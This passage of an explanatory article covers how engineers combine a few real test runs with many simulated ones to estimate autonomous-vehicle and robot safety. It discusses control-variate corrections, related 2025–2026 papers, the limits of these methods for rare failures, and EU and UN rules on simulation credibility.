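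Kim and colleagues did not run a detector on the matching images. If someone did, the number of matches would limit the conclusion. A detector that succeeded on all 50 correct pedestrian images would probably fail on fewer than 6% of such scenes, by the 3/n rule, provided that the images were independent and typical. If it succeeded on both images of driving against traffic, its failure rate in that scenario could still plausibly be as high as 78%. One scenario had no matching images, so engineers would need to record some before they could confirm or refute a failure there.

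Recorded images also allow only an open-loop test, which Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish from a new physical run.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Engineers can estimate a failure rate or an average distance over a set of scenes without knowing that any particular simulated run is accurate. They run a few scenes both on the real system and in simulation, measure the simulator's average error, and use it to correct the estimate from a much larger set of simulated runs.

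Suppose that engineers want to know how close a car comes to other vehicles on average, and that they have four paired runs:

| Scene | Real (m) | Simulated (m) | Difference (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Average | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The real runs alone give an estimated average of 7 m. Another 1,000 simulated scenes, drawn from the same distribution, average 7.2 m. In the pairs, the simulator's distances are 1 m too small on average, so the corrected estimate is 7.2 + 1 = 8.2 m. This is higher than the 7 m from the real runs alone because the four real scenes happened to be tighter than usual, with a simulated average of 6 m instead of 7.2 m.

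The corrected estimate is also more precise than the average of the real distances, which has a standard error of 1.22 m because those distances vary a lot. The differences between paired real and simulated distances vary much less, so their average has a standard error of 0.41 m, and the 1,000 extra simulated runs add almost nothing to it. Without the simulator, the engineers would need about 36 real runs for the same precision. The correction removes the simulator's constant error, but errors that vary from scene to scene make the estimate less precise.

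Statisticians call the simulated result a control variate. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply it by a factor β, which was 1 in the example, before using it. With n pairs, k extra simulated runs and a correlation c between real and simulated results, the best β reduces the variance of the estimate to

(1 − c² · k/(k + n))

times the variance of the real average alone. If k is large, a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves 75%.

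One test of this approach used real driving and a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. For intersections, it had 138 episodes that were both driven and simulated, plus 781 that were only simulated. Real and simulated closest distances had a correlation of 0.995. Using the simulated episodes reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%, and real driving alone would have needed 807 episodes for the same precision. Because the correlation was so high, the main limit on precision was the number of extra simulated episodes, and more of them would have reduced the variance further.

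The same method barely helped with a walking robot, where the correlation was 0.07. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the 200 pairs to train a small model that predicts the real result from the simulated one and the commanded velocity, which raised the correlation to 0.62. The variance fell by only about 6%, which about 13 extra real tests would also have achieved. They write that matching the reduction without the simulator would have taken 38% more real tests, but that figure compares 200 tests with 145 and leaves out the pairs that trained the model.

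*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of correction to a robot arm that picks up objects. With 60 paired trials, the correction reduced the number of hardware trials needed by 20% to 25%. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72 for one controller and 0.59 for another. Without one of the second controller's four starting positions, its correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. That position was hard in both reality and simulation, and the simulator apparently predicted little else. Correlation therefore depends on the set of scenes as well as on the simulator.

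Badithela and colleagues also warn that confidence intervals like those in *Sim2Val* may be too narrow when there are few pairs, because the variance is estimated. My four-scene example would have this problem. Badithela and colleagues use intervals that are valid for any number of trials, provided that the real and simulated trials come from the same distribution. Their test only approximated this condition, since the real objects were about 120 items, mostly toy kitchenware, and the extra simulated ones came from an online library.

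The GoMentum runs show how much a team might gain from a less accurate simulator. Across the 23 track runs, the correlation between the simulated and real smallest distances is about 0.51. With many extra simulations, that would cut the variance by about a quarter, making the 23 runs as informative as about 31. But the method requires randomly drawn scenes, and the researchers chose theirs partly for being close to failure, so these figures are only a rough guide.

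### Weaker requirements on the data

*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for paired runs. The method trains a network to predict the real result from a description of the scene, using simulations, logs from older software and data from other regions. It averages the network's predictions over scenes from the place where the system will operate, and corrects that average with real tests that the network has not seen. This cut the variance of the estimate by up to 38.4%, equivalent to running about 60% more real tests. The training data can come from anywhere, but the estimate is unbiased only if the scenes in the final calculation come from the real operating conditions. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the paired correction to robot arms, with scenes reconstructed as Gaussian splats.

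Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, use simulators to weight real trials, without trying to remove the simulators' bias. Before each real trial, their algorithm uses a collection of simulators to predict whether the result will be above or below the average so far, and gives the trial more weight when the prediction is confident. This beats a plain average only if the weights reduce the variance by more than the square of the bias they introduce. In their test with a real robot arm, a deliberately skewed collection of simulators did not help. They have not yet tried the method on simulators with rich visual sensing, which a perception component would need.

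*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) addresses software updates. Its test reweights real runs of an older, safe controller to determine whether a controller trained in simulation is safe enough to deploy. A poor simulator increases the amount of real data the test needs but does not weaken its guarantee.

### Averages and rare failures

All these estimates concern averages, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge in *Sim2Val*, and rare failures cause a particular problem. Suppose a driving system completes 138 paired runs without failing in simulation or reality. Every paired difference is then zero, so the correction is zero with no apparent uncertainty, and the estimated real failure rate equals the simulated one. But by the 3/n rule, failures that occur only in reality could still affect up to 2.2% of runs. An interval valid for small samples would be wide enough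 to include this possibility.

To detect a condition in which the system always fails, engineers have to estimate each condition separately, using real runs for each one.

### What regulators ask for

European law allows manufacturers to use simulation as evidence if they show that it is credible. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which sets the approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, names five properties to assess:

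- capability: what the simulation can do, and the risks of relying on it;
- accuracy: how well it reproduces the target data;
- correctness: how sound its data and algorithms are;
- usability: the training and processes that its users need;
- fitness for purpose: whether it suits the operating conditions and the assessment.

The manufacturer has to document the assumptions and limits of its models, check the code for numerical errors, analyse which inputs affect the results most, and compare the simulation with physical tests. It also has to choose and justify accuracy measures and thresholds that suit the intended use, because the regulation does not set one numerical accuracy for every simulator. A simulator like the GoMentum one could pass a threshold on average deviation but fail one on the worst deviation.

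The United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations writes rules that many countries apply. Its Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, in force since 2021, lets manufacturers use simulation to check their safety concept if they show that the tool is valid for the scenario, including by comparison with physical tests. The forum's guidelines for automated driving combine simulation with track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles in service. Member countries have been drafting general rules for automated driving systems, with adoption planned for June 2026.
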